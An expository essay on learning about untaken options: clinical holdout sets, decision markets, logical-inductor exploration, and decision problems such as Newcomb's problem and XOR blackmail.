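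The estimates became much less certain for settings that the random numbers had rarely reached, because a few pages got very large weights and dominated the result. Bottou and colleagues dropped any page whose weight exceeded a limit, and widened the margin of error by the most that the dropped pages could have contributed. If that part of the margin is large, collecting more pages in the same way won't help much, and the experimenter needs to randomise more widely.

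### Patients without a score

In medicine, a practical reason to withhold predictions altogether is that acting on them distorts the records later used to update them. Doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat, and if the treatment works, fewer high-risk patients fall ill. When developers refit the score to these records, it underestimates how likely those patients are to fall ill without treatment, and doctors may stop treating the people who need it most.

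*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors treat these patients according to ordinary good practice, and developers refit the score using this group alone. Like a counterfactual oracle, the refitted score estimates what happens when no prediction is available. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace the holdout set, because doctors didn't choose them at random.

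The paper also explains why a forecast that comes true may be the wrong aim. A patient's risk might be 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, a score of 30% could be perfectly accurate, because it prompts a milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. A score of 50%, the untreated risk, would get the patient more treatment.

How many patients should go without? Let N be the number of patients, n the number held out, k₁ the average cost of care without a score, and k₂(n) the average cost with a score fitted to n patients. The total is

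k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

A larger holdout leaves more people without a score but gives everyone else a better one. The paper calculates the best size for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. In a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a score refitted every five years, N is 400,000, and the best holdout is about 10,271 pregnancies (90% interval 8,103 to 12,438), or 2.6%. A different estimation method gave 13,313 but almost the same expected number of cases, 8,164 against 8,172, so the exact size hardly matters. The calculation was done without the original patient data and relied partly on simulated records, so these numbers describe a proposed holdout, not one that any hospital ran. Going by the paper's rounded figures, the people held out would have at most a few dozen extra cases.

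The case for a holdout depends on risks changing over time, since otherwise nobody needs to refit the score. Risks don't always change over a few years. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* concerns SPARRA, a score that gives Scottish doctors each patient's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Its third version ran from 2013 to 2023 with new scores every month but no refitting. A model for the fourth version, fitted to data up to May 2014, was not significantly less accurate in May 2017. For a score like that, withholding predictions shortly before an update seems easier to justify than withholding them continuously.

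*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses whether it is ethical to withhold a score from some patients so that it can be refitted. Clinical trials usually rely on equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among doctors about which treatment is better. If a score has already proved useful, that uncertainty is gone, and the patients held out can expect slightly worse care for the benefit of others. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choice, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the refitted score could be biased. Holding out whole hospitals or districts gives patients in the same place the same care, but care then differs between places.

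Chislett and colleagues think a holdout without consent could be defensible for SPARRA, because an emergency admission is usually not imminent and the score is one of many things a doctor considers. They reject a holdout, even with patients' consent, for the Epic Sepsis Model, which checks hospital patients for signs of sepsis every 15 minutes. But an outdated score also does the most harm in the settings where withholding a score is most dangerous.

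Researchers in Wales tested whether a risk score helps by introducing it to 32 general practices in random order, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* reports that, among 230,099 people, emergency admissions, which the score was meant to help prevent, rose by 1%, time in hospital by 3%, and costs by £76 per person (95% interval £46 to £106). The programme included training and support, and the health service was also starting to pay practices to focus on high-risk patients, so the scores may not be solely responsible for the increases. Checking how well the predictions matched the outcomes could not have revealed this result. The result also weakens the ethical objection to withholding scores, since patients lose nothing when a score that doesn't help is withheld.

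### Forecasts about options nobody takes

A company is choosing between solar and wind power and asks experts how likely each is to make a profit. It will see the result of only the one it picks. In a decision market, experts forecast the result of each option, the company uses the forecasts to choose, and the forecasts for the options it rejects are normally void.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how a prediction market can reward lying when a company uses it to choose between projects. Suppose the market gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to forecast agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. Experts earn money for improving on the previous forecast for the project the company picks. If this expert is honest, the company picks wind, where the expert has improved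 nothing, and the expected payment is zero. If the expert instead says that wind has no chance, the company picks solar. The honest correction about solar then earns 2/9 on average, and nobody tests the lie about wind.

This is a deliberately planted spurious counterfactual. Chen and colleagues prove that forecasters have a strict incentive to report honestly about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The payment can then use inverse-probability weighting, which divides the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. If the company picks its favourite option 99% of the time and the other option 1% of the time, the honest expert earns 0.01 × (2/9)/0.01 = 2/9 on average for the correction about solar, even though the company will probably choose wind. Lying about wind costs the expert 0.32 on average, so the expert no longer gains by lying.

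The company has to take what looks like the worse option 1% of the time, and scores in those cases are 100 times larger. Forecasters also have to believe that the company will do this. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) finds that they don't need to know the exact rule for choosing, as long as they trust that any option could be chosen. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests avoiding random choice by scoring forecasts of an observable stand-in for each option's results, but the difficulty is then finding a good stand-in. Chen and colleagues show that a company can also pay a single expert to recommend an option, with no randomness, but it then doesn't get trustworthy forecasts for the alternatives.

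In 2025, bloggers and economists argued over the same problem in futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to make decisions using conditional prediction markets. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight argues that these markets measure correlation, while a decision maker needs to know what a decision would cause. For example, traders might expect Tesla's share price to be lower if its board fires Elon Musk, but only because a board willing to fire him might also do other things that hurt the company.

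Letting the market make the decision doesn't remove the problem, according to Dynomight. Suppose there are two coins, each with a contract that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. The market flips the coin with the more expensive contract, and anyone who bought the other contract gets their money back. You are sure that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. You think there is a 59% chance that coin B always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but you should pay more for coin B's contract. If other traders find out that B always lands heads, they will bid up its price and you will win. If they find out that it always lands tails, they will sell, and you will get your money back.

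Dynomight also proves that no payout formula makes people bet their true beliefs if the market always cancels bets below some price. This is compatible with the result of Chen and colleagues, because such a rule gives some options no chance of being tested. If a lottery sometimes chose the coin, and bets counted only when it did, a contract on A would be worth 60 cents and one on B 59 cents.

One commenter replied that the argument applies only to bets that don't push an option into first place. A trader risks little money by buying a contract on amputating a patient's leg while that option looks unlikely to be chosen, because the market will probably refund the purchase. If the price rises until amputation is about to win, traders who think it a bad idea will sell. So the market might still choose well, although the prices of unlikely options are inaccurate. Hanson answered that prices should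 settle on whichever conditional estimate makes the most money, and that a decision maker should use that estimate. His later post, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, adds that prices conditional on random decisions also solve the problem.

The commenter's limited point seems right, but the commenter concedes that the price doesn't show what an unlikely option would have led to, which is what matters for a self-counterfactual. Both sides seem to agree that randomising would fix this, and they disagree mostly about how often the fault leads to bad decisions.

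### When everyone gets the new forecast

Changing one person's prediction shows what happens to that person while everyone else's prediction stays the same. Introducing a new predictor changes them all at once. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues write the difference as

E[Yᵢ | Xᵢ = x, do(f = f_new)] ≠ E[Yᵢ | Xᵢ = x, do(Ŷᵢ = f_new(x))].

On the left, everyone gets predictions from the new predictor f_new. On the right, only person i gets f_new's prediction. The two sides are equal if one person's prediction never affects another person's outcome, an assumption the paper's main results rely on.

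Car navigation breaks that assumption. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a driver's travel time depends on what the other drivers were told, and *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes route predictions that turn out wrong because they cause traffic jams. Suppose the main road always takes 30 minutes, and a side road takes 15 minutes plus 0.3 minutes for every 1% of drivers who use it. If an app sends a random 1% of drivers down the side road, their trip takes 15.3 minutes, about half as long as on the main road. If the app then sends everyone that way, the trip takes 45 minutes. The experiment correctly measured the travel time when 1% of drivers take the side road, and a larger sample of drivers at the same 1% would have given the same result.

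The same could happen with the companies. If investors have a fixed amount of money, a higher forecast for company 20 may draw funds from companies 19 and 21. Varying one forecast at a time would show an effect of 0.6 per unit, but that effect might disappear if the oracle raised all 26 forecasts together.

The usual remedy is to randomise whole groups that don't affect one another much, such as cities or hospitals. This also helps when doctors who have used a score learn its patterns and apply them to patients without scores. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest avoiding that problem by having some doctors treat only held-out patients. But randomising groups reduces the number of independent draws. The Welsh trial, for example, followed 230,099 people but randomised only 32 practices.

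Some systems are hard to divide into independent groups. Bing could easily show different versions to different users, but its advertisers compete with one another in the same auctions, and Bottou and colleagues think that controlling for users and advertisers at once is probably impossible. They therefore asked what a new minimum would have done "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". If Bing raised the minimum permanently, advertisers would presumably change their bids, and the five weeks of random pages don't show by how much.

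A newspaper that prints one forecast a day for the whole country cannot give different forecasts to different groups, so it can only randomise over days. If it prints a random number on 1% of days, it gets three or four useful days a year.

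## How does occasional random action correct beliefs about actions an agent never chooses?

In the experiments above, someone outside the predictor decided when to vary its answers. An agent that learns from its own choices can introduce the variation itself by occasionally taking an action it expects to be worse. The theory is most developed for agents that use a logical inductor to predict their own behaviour.

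### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Every mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If a share in "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" costs 10 cents, the reasoner currently gives that statement a probability of 10%. Traders, which are programs, buy and sell shares while a slow process proves theorems one after another. The prices form a logical inductor if no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

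The paper gives an algorithm that meets this condition by simulating an economy of traders and setting each day's prices so that none of them can exploit the market. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, so it would still count as a logical inductor if someone set every price to zero on day 23.

The output of a deterministic program is a mathematical fact, so the market can also price statements about what the agent will do. Aₙ is the agent's action on day n, Uₙ is its payoff, and Pₙ is the day's prices. Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10) is the expected payoff under these prices if the agent takes the $10.

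Traders can bet on this conditional expectation with ordinary shares. Suppose the payoff is either 0 or 1, and the market gives a probability q that it is 1 if the agent takes the $10. A trader who thinks q is too high sells one share of "the agent takes the $10 and the payoff is 1" and buys q shares of "the agent takes the $10". At the market's prices, the two trades together cost nothing. If the agent takes the $5, all these shares are worthless and the trader neither gains nor loses. If the agent takes the $10 and the payoff is 1, the trader owes $1 and receives q, losing 1 − q.

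### A false bet that never loses

In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose taking the $5 pays 0.5 and taking the $10 pays 1. The agent takes the $5 if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) is greater than Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10), and otherwise takes the $10. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, the rich trader mentioned earlier keeps this agent taking the $5 forever. The trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that the payoff will be 0.5 if the agent takes the $5 and 0 if it takes the $10. No other trader can afford to move these prices much. The agent takes the $5, so the first bet is accurate, the second is void, and the trader can repeat both the next day at no cost.

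A better-informed trader can't profit from the false price, because a bet that the $10 pays well is void too. The market therefore still meets the definition of a logical inductor. (The construction assumes that the market learns each day's result by the next day. If results take longer, the rich trader can do the same thing on days that are further apart.)

This shows only that some logical inductors trap the agent. In the talk *What would I do*, Garrabrant (2020) says that the outcome for a similar agent depends on the particular inductor. A reader of the earlier post asked whether one very rich trader represented the real difficulty. The researcher Sam Eisenstat replied that the market's behaviour is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often consider worst cases. Eisenstat expected such problems to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, but called this a difficult question.

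Eisenstat also noted that this example has an easier solution. The rule linking actions to payoffs is so simple that the agent can prove what the $10 pays, and a market whose prices obey basic logic and give proven statements probability 1 would predict that payoff correctly. The difficulty returns when the agent can't prove what an action leads to and has to generalise from experience. Someone at Garrabrant's talk compared this situation to a robot in Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* that never crosses the street, even when no cars are coming. Since it has never crossed, it doesn't know whether it would be hit.

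### What exploration changes

The standard repair is ε-exploration. In the version from *Two Major Obstacles*, the agent runs this program each day:

```
if Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) < ε:                            take the $5
else if Pₙ(Aₙ = 10) < ε:                      take the $10
else if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10):   take the $5
else:                                         take the $10
```

The first two lines make the agent take any option that the market is nearly sure it won't take.

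Suppose ε is 1% and the rich trader's bets keep the agent taking the $5. Other traders notice that the agent never takes the $10, so the price of "the agent takes the $10" falls. When it drops below 1 cent, the second line makes the agent take the $10. The payoff is 1, and this time the conditional bets count. The rich trader sold at a price near zero, so it loses almost $1 on every contract to the traders who bet against it.

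The price can't stay below 1 cent after that, because anyone who bought at that price would make a large profit each time. It also can't stay well above 1 cent while the agent hardly ever takes the $10. The agent therefore takes the $10 on roughly one day in a hundred, and the rich trader loses money each time. The trader could make its money last longer by betting less, but then other traders would set the price. Eventually the rich trader can no longer hold the price down. The market's expected payoff for the $10 rises to 1, the agent starts choosing the $10 deliberately, and from then on it takes the $5 only to explore.

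As a result, the agent takes the $10 on all but about a fraction ε of days. More precisely, the "lower density" of days on which it takes the $5 is at most ε, meaning that the share of days spent on the $5 keeps returning to about ε or less but may be higher in between. According to a reply in the comments on the talk, a self-predicting program can take the same option many times in a row and still be unpredictable. If the share settles at 1%, the agent averages $9.95 a day instead of $5.

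Later theory applies the testing requirement to hypotheses. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) requires a rational agent with limited computing power to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and to follow those that deliver the high rewards they promise. Such an agent would also test a hypothesis that promised $10 for taking the $10.

### Exploring without a coin

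The program above is deterministic and explores by predicting its own actions. Garrabrant says in the talk that instead of telling an algorithm to flip a coin, you can tell it to predict what it would do and then do the opposite. A program that goes left when it gives "I go left" a probability below one half, and right otherwise, ends up looking like a fair coin to its own predictor.

It is often convenient to separate the decision to explore from the choice of action. This takes a statement Sₙ that refers to its own price:

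Sₙ is true exactly when Pₙ(Sₙ) < ε.

Sₙ is the statement "on day n, the market gives this statement a probability below ε". Gödel's diagonal lemma, a standard result in logic, guarantees that such statements exist. The agent explores on the days when Sₙ is true.

To see what the market can predict about Sₙ, again let ε be 1%:

- If the price is half a cent, Sₙ is true. A trader who buys a share pays half a cent for something worth $1.
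- If the price is 2 cents, Sₙ is false. A trader who sells a share gets 2 cents for something worth nothing.

If either kind of mispricing continued forever, a trader could make unlimited profits from it, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out. The price therefore has to approach 1 cent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the same result for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1. Whether Sₙ is true depends on whether the price is slightly above or slightly below 1 cent, and the traders can't tell which. Sₙ looks 1% likely to them, since they would buy if it looked likelier and sell if it looked less likely.

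They compare this to having a friend with a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 tomorrow morning, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. Becoming confident that the claim is true makes it false, and becoming confident that it is false makes it true. Your belief ends up so close to 80% that you don't know whether the scanner will show it above or below.

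The rules require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader can't cheat by reading the exact price and jumping from buying to selling at exactly 1 cent. The exploration is unpredictable only to the inductor and other programs with similar limits. Someone with enough computing power to work out the price precisely could still tell whether Sₙ is true.

That is enough to defeat the rich trader, but exploring on a fixed timetable would not be. *Predictable Exploration* (2017) considers a pseudorandom source that the inductor can easily predict, in the hope of learning what happens when an agent takes an action reliably. But the agent can then tell which action it will take, so nothing guarantees that its expectations about the other actions are sensible. For example, if the agent took the $10 on every hundredth day, the rich trader could bet honestly on those days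 and falsely on the other 99, when its bets about the $10 would be void.

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) studies the best estimates that a program with limited time can make of mathematical facts. Kosoy shows that if it is hard enough to work out that a condition is false, estimates that assume the condition are well defined even when it is false. Any two optimal estimators will give nearly the same answers on average. This suggests that an agent that can't tell whether it is about to explore may have a stable answer to "what if I take the $5?" on a day when it takes the $10. But agreement between estimators doesn't show that the answer is right, and nobody can check it on that day.

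### Two agents that use exploration differently

Researchers have used the statement Sₙ to build two agents, LIEDT and LICDT, which are logical-inductor versions of evidential and causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out, while causal decision theory recommends the action that would cause the best results.

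When Sₙ is true, both agents explore by taking whichever action the market thinks least likely, given that the agent is exploring. In the long run, each action then happens with a frequency of at least ε divided by the number of actions. With two actions and ε at 1%, that is 0.5%. When Sₙ is false, they choose as follows:

- **LIEDT** takes the action a with the highest Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a), the expected payoff given that it takes a.
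- **LICDT** takes the action a with the highest Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a and Sₙ), the expected payoff given that it takes a while exploring.

LICDT treats its exploration as a randomised trial and ignores all other data. The hope is that a random action is unrelated to anything another party has predicted about the agent, so any difference in payoff comes from the action.

Suppose an agent has faced the 5-and-10 problem 10,000 times with ε at 1%, and deliberately chose the $10 whenever it wasn't exploring. It will have taken each option about 50 times while exploring. Both methods estimate the value of the $5 from the same 50 cases, since the agent never took it deliberately. For the $10, LIEDT uses about 9,950 cases, while LICDT uses only the 50 exploratory ones. Once an agent has settled on one action, the two methods can therefore disagree only about that action, and only if its payoff differs when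 the agent chooses it deliberately.

In the simplest case, a theorem shows that LIEDT and LICDT converge to the same behaviour. It assumes that the payoff depends only on the action, that this dependence is the same in every round and for every agent, and that no two actions have the same payoff. Exploration keeps the probability of every action above zero, so the inductor eventually learns each payoff to any desired accuracy. Once the estimates rank the actions correctly, both agents take the best one except when exploring. With payoffs of 0.5 and 1, for example, the ranking is correct if each estimate is less than 0.25 away from the truth. The theorem excludes ties because tiny errors would then decide which action looked best. It doesn't cover Newcomb's problem, in which the payoff also depends on what someone predicted the agent would do.

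### Rare actions give poor estimates

Exploration keeps conditional expectations from dividing by zero, but dividing by a small number also causes problems. *Musings on Exploration* (2018), a post that argues against exploration steps, draws on Kosoy's theorem about estimating the probability of one thing given another. A program can estimate the probability that both are true and divide by its estimate for the condition. Kosoy proves that the result is as good as an efficient program can do, provided that the condition isn't too rare. As the condition gets rarer, the division magnifies any error in the original estimates by roughly one over the condition's probability.

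Suppose the $10 always pays in full, but the inductor's probability for "the agent takes the $10 and gets paid" is too low by 0.002. If the agent takes the $10 half the time, the estimated chance of payment is 0.498/0.5, or 99.6%. If it takes the $10 only 1% of the time, the estimate is 0.008/0.01, or 80%, so the same error lowers the estimate 50 times as much.

This adds to the sampling error from having few exploratory cases, so a designer can't avoid the downsides of exploration just by choosing a tiny ε. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.01% makes bad actions 100 times rarer, but magnifies errors about them 100 times more. Some designs gradually reduce exploration to zero, but they need extra precautions.

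When someone at the talk called it awful to have to add a strange rule just to get accurate beliefs, Garrabrant agreed, but described exploration as the best available way of dealing with spurious counterfactuals. According to one commenter, people seem to manage without exploration because they assume the world follows simple rules, which lets them predict the results of many things they have never tried. It is logically possible that the universe would reward them for diving into a sewer, and they would never find out. An agent that can't assume simple rules has to accept some failures in order to learn.

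### Mistakes that can't be undone

Taking the $5 once in a hundred days costs very little, but some actions are too dangerous to try even once. *Musings on Exploration* gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits.

Imagine an agent with ten possible actions, one of which is irreversible and disastrous. If it explores on 1% of rounds and picks evenly among the ten, it has a 0.1% chance of disaster each round. Its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is about 37%, and its chance of surviving 10,000 is about 1 in 22,000.

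The result about the $10 avoids this problem because each round has a separate payoff, so nothing the agent does on day 7 can lower its payoff on day 8. *Musings on Exploration* points out that such a setting can't represent an irreversible mistake.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that the danger extends beyond crude random exploration. They consider agents whose expected future reward, in any environment a computer could simulate, eventually approaches the best still achievable from their current position. If the real environment doesn't offer near-perfect rewards forever, such an agent is certain either to be destroyed or to reach a point where it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would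 normally have such opportunities.

The proof starts by supposing that the agent tries some plan only a limited number of times. Some possible world then fits everything the agent has seen, but in that world trying the plan once more would bring maximum reward forever. The agent would do badly there, which breaks the guarantee. So it has to keep trying every plan for as long as it keeps getting the chance, including plans that could destroy it. If a plan destroys the agent with probability at least c on each attempt, the chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − c)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

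The theorem doesn't directly cover ε-exploration, which can miss very rare features of an environment and so lacks the guarantee. But an agent that explores randomly at a fixed rate can still get into trouble. If three particular actions in a row cause disaster, and the agent takes each with a probability of at least 0.5%, then every opportunity carries at least a 1 in 8 million chance of disaster, and disaster is certain given endless opportunities.

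The alternative is to explore only when the information seems worth the risk. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while an uncertain one gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. There is a 50% chance that the uncertain action never starts giving 1. At the start, trying it once is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, trying again is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent sensibly stops trying it.

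*Musings on Exploration* favours this approach, and expects an agent with a built-in exploration step to remove it from its own code. A commenter replied that an agent that recognised how useful exploration was would keep it. But the approach can bring back the original problem. If an agent starts out thinking it very likely that any departure from one fixed course of action leads to permanent misery, it will never depart from that course and never learn that it was wrong. The post acknowledges this weakness, but suggests that an agent can usually rule out false fears with safer evidence, just as small nuclear tests and modelling show what a full arsenal would do.

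### Learning from simpler agents or from a mentor

One reply to the danger of exploring is that an agent can learn from what happened when simpler versions of itself explored, rather than making the mistakes itself. The n in Aₙ represents computing power as well as days, so each agent in the sequence uses an inductor that has run longer than the previous one. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* suggests that a very large mind facing the 5-and-10 problem could simulate a smaller mind facing the same problem and see what each choice pays. Any particular agent might still explore and ruin itself, but few would.

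The post's author replied that this doesn't make the agents explore any less, because in the standard design they explore infinitely often over the whole sequence. The suggestion seems most useful when the simpler agents are simulations. If they act in the same world as their successors, their irreversible mistakes affect every later agent.

The other reply is to leave exploration to someone who knows what to avoid. Cohen and colleagues design an agent called Mentee that sometimes lets a mentor, such as a human expert, choose its actions. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it takes the actions it currently estimates to be best. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over control falls to zero, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

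Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid containing walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, while a trap gave a reward of −30 on every step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps and did better on average than both the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps.

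Mentee's guarantee doesn't make it safe overall, because it can still generalise badly and destroy itself while doing what it thinks best. A careful mentor doesn't provide the missing observations either. This mentor never stepped on a trap, so the positivity condition fails for that action, and Mentee's beliefs about traps come from the model of the grid that its designers gave it. The same applies to a good action that the mentor never takes, which Mentee may avoid for ever because of a false belief while still matching its mentor.

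## Is an action taken at random the same as one taken by decision?

An agent that explores can take the $10 because it expects the $10 to pay more or because its exploration step has fired. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant argues that the world may respond differently in the two cases, and calls this a larger problem than the occasional disastrous action. For example, the program may take longer to reach the action one way than the other. More importantly, other people can often predict what an agent does every day, but not what it does once in a hundred days without warning.

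Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each morning. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same either way. A trial like this will probably show that careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the longer journeys. But if the manufacturer then sells cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting them off. Journeys become longer than they were in the trial, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Even a single car could have this problem if other drivers knew its habits, so the cause isn't only that many cars have changed at once.

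### Newcomb's problem

The standard example of a reward that depends on a prediction is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) gives Nozick's description of it. The first of two boxes contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the second ("one-boxing"). A being that is very good at predicting people has already put the million in the second box if it predicted you would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

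People who take one box almost always leave with $1 million, while people who take both almost always leave with $1,000, which seems a good reason to take one. The argument for taking both is that the $1 million is already in the box or it isn't, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* trying to resolve the problem, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both.

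Demski has a version for agents that use a logical inductor, in which the predictor uses the same inductor as the agent. Write P for the probability that the inductor gives to the agent's one-boxing this time. The payoff is

U = 10P − 1 if the agent takes one box,

U = 10P if the agent takes both.

An agent takes only the second box with probability P, and the predictor fills that box with the same probability. The second box is worth 10 when full, and an agent that takes only that box gives up the 1 in the other. On average, the agent therefore gets 9P more than one that always takes both boxes, so the best policy is to one-box as often as possible.

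Exploration leads the agent to the opposite conclusion. The inductor can't tell when the agent is about to explore, so P is the same whichever box the agent ends up taking. Two-boxing therefore always looks better by exactly 1, because 10P − (10P − 1) = 1. With two actions and ε at 0.01, the agent can't take either action less than about 0.5% of the time, so P has to stay between 0.005 and 0.995:

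| P, the probability of one-boxing | Payoff for one-boxing | Payoff for two-boxing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 8.95 | 9.95 | 8.96 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| 0.005 | −0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

An agent that starts in the top row notices that it gets 9.95 instead of 8.95 on the rare occasions when it two-boxes, so it switches to two-boxing. The inductor learns of the change, P falls, and the agent ends up in the bottom row. There it still finds, correctly, that two-boxing yields 1 more. LIEDT and LICDT, the evidential and causal agents described earlier, both end up two-boxing.

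The agent's records show its income falling as P falls, and the inductor can learn the formula for U. But the agent's decision rule only compares the two actions at the current value of P, and never compares one value of P with another.

The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Garrabrant considers an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate the agent. If the opponent cooperates with probability P, where P is now the chance that the agent cooperates, the agent gets 2P − 1 by cooperating and 2P by defecting. This is Demski's formula with 2 in place of 10. The agent's random defections get high payoffs because the opponent didn't foresee them, so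 the agent learns to defect, and the opponent gradually learns to do the same.

### What if the predictor foresees the exploration?

The result changes if the predictor knows exactly what the agent will do, including when it explores. The second box is then full whenever the agent takes one box and empty whenever it takes both, so one-boxing yields 9 and two-boxing yields 0. A few exploratory rounds are enough to show this, and both LIEDT and LICDT learn to take one box.

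Between these extremes, suppose the predictor foresees the actual choice in a fraction q of rounds and relies on P in the rest. The average payoffs are then

10(q + (1 − q)P) − 1 for one-boxing,

10(1 − q)P for two-boxing.

The difference is 10q − 1, so exploration favours one-boxing only if the predictor foresees the choice more than 10% of the time. The average payoff of the whole policy is 9P regardless of q. Reliable one-boxing is therefore equally valuable in all these cases, but exploration reveals its value only when the predictor foresees enough of the individual random choices.

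Nozick rules out randomising in another way. If the being predicts that you will base your choice on a random event, it leaves the second box empty. On a strict reading, an agent known to explore never gets the million, even if it takes one box 99.5% of the time. Its exploration then correctly shows that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, but the second box is empty because the agent explores.

The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, finds this rule unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deciding. Neal also mentions a version by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, essentially the same as Demski's, in which someone who takes one box with probability p finds the million there with probability p. In this version, evidential decision theory recommends p = 1 and causal decision theory recommends p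 = 0.

Neal argues that two-boxing is right in any version of the problem that someone could stage today, such as one where the predictor sorts people into categories and looks up what most people in each category did. Neal recommends one-boxing only if the predictor simulates each person's thoughts almost perfectly, because you might then be the simulation, whose choice determines what goes into the real box. On this view, Demski's agent learns the right choice from exploration. But people who disagree about two-boxing can all accept the table, which shows that the agent would be richer if it were the kind that takes one box.

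### Where trial and error ends up

Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result for reinforcement learning agents that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. The reward may depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. If such an agent settles on a policy, and its estimates are accurate for that policy, then the policy must be ratifiable. That is, every action the policy uses has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy.

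In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. One-boxing isn't ratifiable because an agent known to take one box would gain by taking both once. If the agent doesn't explore every action indefinitely, a weaker condition applies, and any policy that always takes the same action satisfies it, including one-boxing. So an agent that wrongly believes two-boxing pays badly, and never tests the belief, may keep one-boxing, which is the better policy. Exploration would correct the belief but lower the agent's income.

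The loss can be much larger than in Newcomb's problem. In another of their examples, one action always pays 1 more than the other, but both lose 100 times the squared distance between ½ and the agent's probability of taking the better-paying action. The best policy takes the better-paying action 50.5% of the time and earns about 0.5 on average. An agent that tries both actions correctly finds that one pays 1 more at every stage. If it then always takes that action, it earns −24.

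Sometimes the agent never settles on an action. In a problem called Death in Damascus, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who can predict your policy, chooses between the cities with the same probabilities you do. Surviving is worth 10. An agent that stays in Damascus 99% of the time survives 99% of its random trips to Aleppo, so it concludes that Aleppo is safer and switches. Those trips accurately show how safe Aleppo is for an agent that rarely goes there, but once the agent switches, Damascus becomes the safer city. With ε at 0.01, the agent survives only about 2% of the time whichever city it currently favours, for an average of about 0.2, while choosing evenly between the cities would earn an average of 5.

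### XOR blackmail

In XOR blackmail, relying on its exploratory rounds can mislead LICDT even if the random draw is unrelated to the harm the agent fears.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the agent 2. A blackmailer can predict both the disaster and the agent's response to a letter asking for 1. The blackmailer sends the letter if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster is happening, or the agent would pay. ("XOR" is the logician's name for "one or the other but not both".) The blackmailer doesn't cause the disaster, and paying doesn't prevent it. There are four cases:

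| Disaster? | Response to a letter | Does a letter arrive? | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Pay | Yes | 1 |
| No | Refuse | No | 0 |
| Yes | Pay | No | 2 |
| Yes | Refuse | Yes | 2 |

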